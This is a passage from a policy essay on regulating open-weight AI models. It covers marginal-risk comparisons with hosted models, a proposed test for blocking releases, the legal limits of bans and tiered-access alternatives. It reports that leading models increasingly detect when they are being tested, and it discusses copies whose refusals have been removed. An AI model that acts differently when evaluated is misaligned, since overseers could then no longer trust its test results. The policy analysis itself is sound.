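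A fair comparison between an open-weight model and a hosted one has to use what people can actually get from each, with the open-weight model's refusals removed. Comparing ability alone can give a different answer. Suppose a hosted model can help with 100 kinds of attack, but its filters stop 90 of them. An open-weight model that can help with 80 would look weaker on a test of ability, but it would help a criminal with at least 70 kinds of attack that the hosted model would not.

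Small increases also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the number of intrusions by 4%, 1,000 intrusions become about 1,480, though no single release looks alarming. A regulator could guard against this by comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, as well as with its latest rivals.

Developers rarely make either comparison well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It also reports that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. The framework would reserve the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open-weight models more capable than the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add.

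Buytaert uses marginal risk in a two-part test for blocking a release. A government should have clear evidence that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do. It should also have clear evidence that blocking publication would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than merely send people to another country or website. Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties or something comparable, so fraud and the attack on the retired couple would not count. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this test, but expected that one would.

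The requirement to show that blocking a release would help is useful because it rules out bans that only punish law-abiding users. But every government could refuse to act by arguing that another country would soon allow a similar release, much as each company in the pharmacy case could say that a rival would have supplied the customer. A delay can also be useful, so the test should count what defenders could do with the time gained. Six months might let software companies repair thousands of flaws, though it would be too short to prepare for a new virus.

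Requiring clear evidence is harder to defend, because the government has to show that a release is dangerous while the developer has the model and most of the test results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that withholding a model takes more confidence in evaluations than existing methods yet provide. Under Buytaert's standard, that uncertainty favours publication, even though nobody can reverse it. This is reasonable for most models, since the possible harm is limited. But if a model might help cause a pandemic, it would be better to make the developer show that the release adds little danger.

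### Could a ban work?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one, which depends on what the ban covers.

A government could forbid businesses to use certain models. Most would obey, but their foreign competitors would not have to. Neither Amodei nor Uren thinks such a ban would be a sensible response.

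A government could instead forbid repositories and cloud companies from supplying a model. MacCarthy thinks this would work better than critics admit, because people usually download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would seldom look. MacCarthy compares this to bans on guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some criminals ignore them. The comparison is fair for casual users, but a ban would offer less protection against a catastrophe, which might need only one determined person with a copy from an offshore site.

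American law may also block some restrictions. Stout notes that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions, exempts informational materials, and that courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects rules on services and transactions to survive in court more easily than a ban on a free file. Khawam similarly concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

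A ban would be most effective before the developer publishes anything, when one identifiable company has every copy, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department's order took effect in June 2026. But only the developer's own government can reliably enforce such a ban. The United States could stop Meta from releasing a model, but would have to persuade China to stop Moonshot. MacCarthy thinks the two countries could agree on such bans where both see the same narrow danger, and points to their existing cooperation against child pornography networks and online scam centres.

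None of these bans would affect copy D now that it exists. A ban on publication could have prevented it by keeping the original weights off the internet.

### Between publishing and withholding

A developer can choose a level of access between full publication and a completely closed model. CFG proposes a tiered system in which developers could release a model more openly the more safety they can demonstrate. AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and test methods. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* compares one intermediate tier to medical databases, which only approved people may use. The table sets out several options.

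| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can still stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Access through an API first, the weights later | All use, until it publishes the weights | Serious misuse may begin only after publication |
| Weights for approved institutions | The whole model, under contract | Access for new applicants | One leak has the same effect as publication |
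| Part of the weights | A model that works only with the developer's servers | All use of the complete model | Slower answers, and an attacker may reconstruct the missing part |
| A version without dangerous knowledge | The weights of a safer model | Nothing after release | Somebody may teach it what is missing |
| Training data, code and test results, but no weights | Material for research | All use of its own model | A rich organisation could train a similar model |

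Staged release is one way to allow time for preparation. A developer could let security teams use a new model for four months, repair the flaws they found, and then publish the weights if nothing alarming had happened. The delay would do the developer little harm if no rival released a similar model first, but that is unlikely in a competitive market, so a voluntary pause would put the developers that took it at a disadvantage.

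Publishing a version without dangerous knowledge may become more practical. Amodei calls research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If training could confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of a model, a developer could publish the rest and keep that part on its own servers for approved researchers. Copy D would still refuse nothing, but it would contain less of the dangerous knowledge. That would help against biological weapons, but the copy's owner could still use it to write a convincing fraudulent email.
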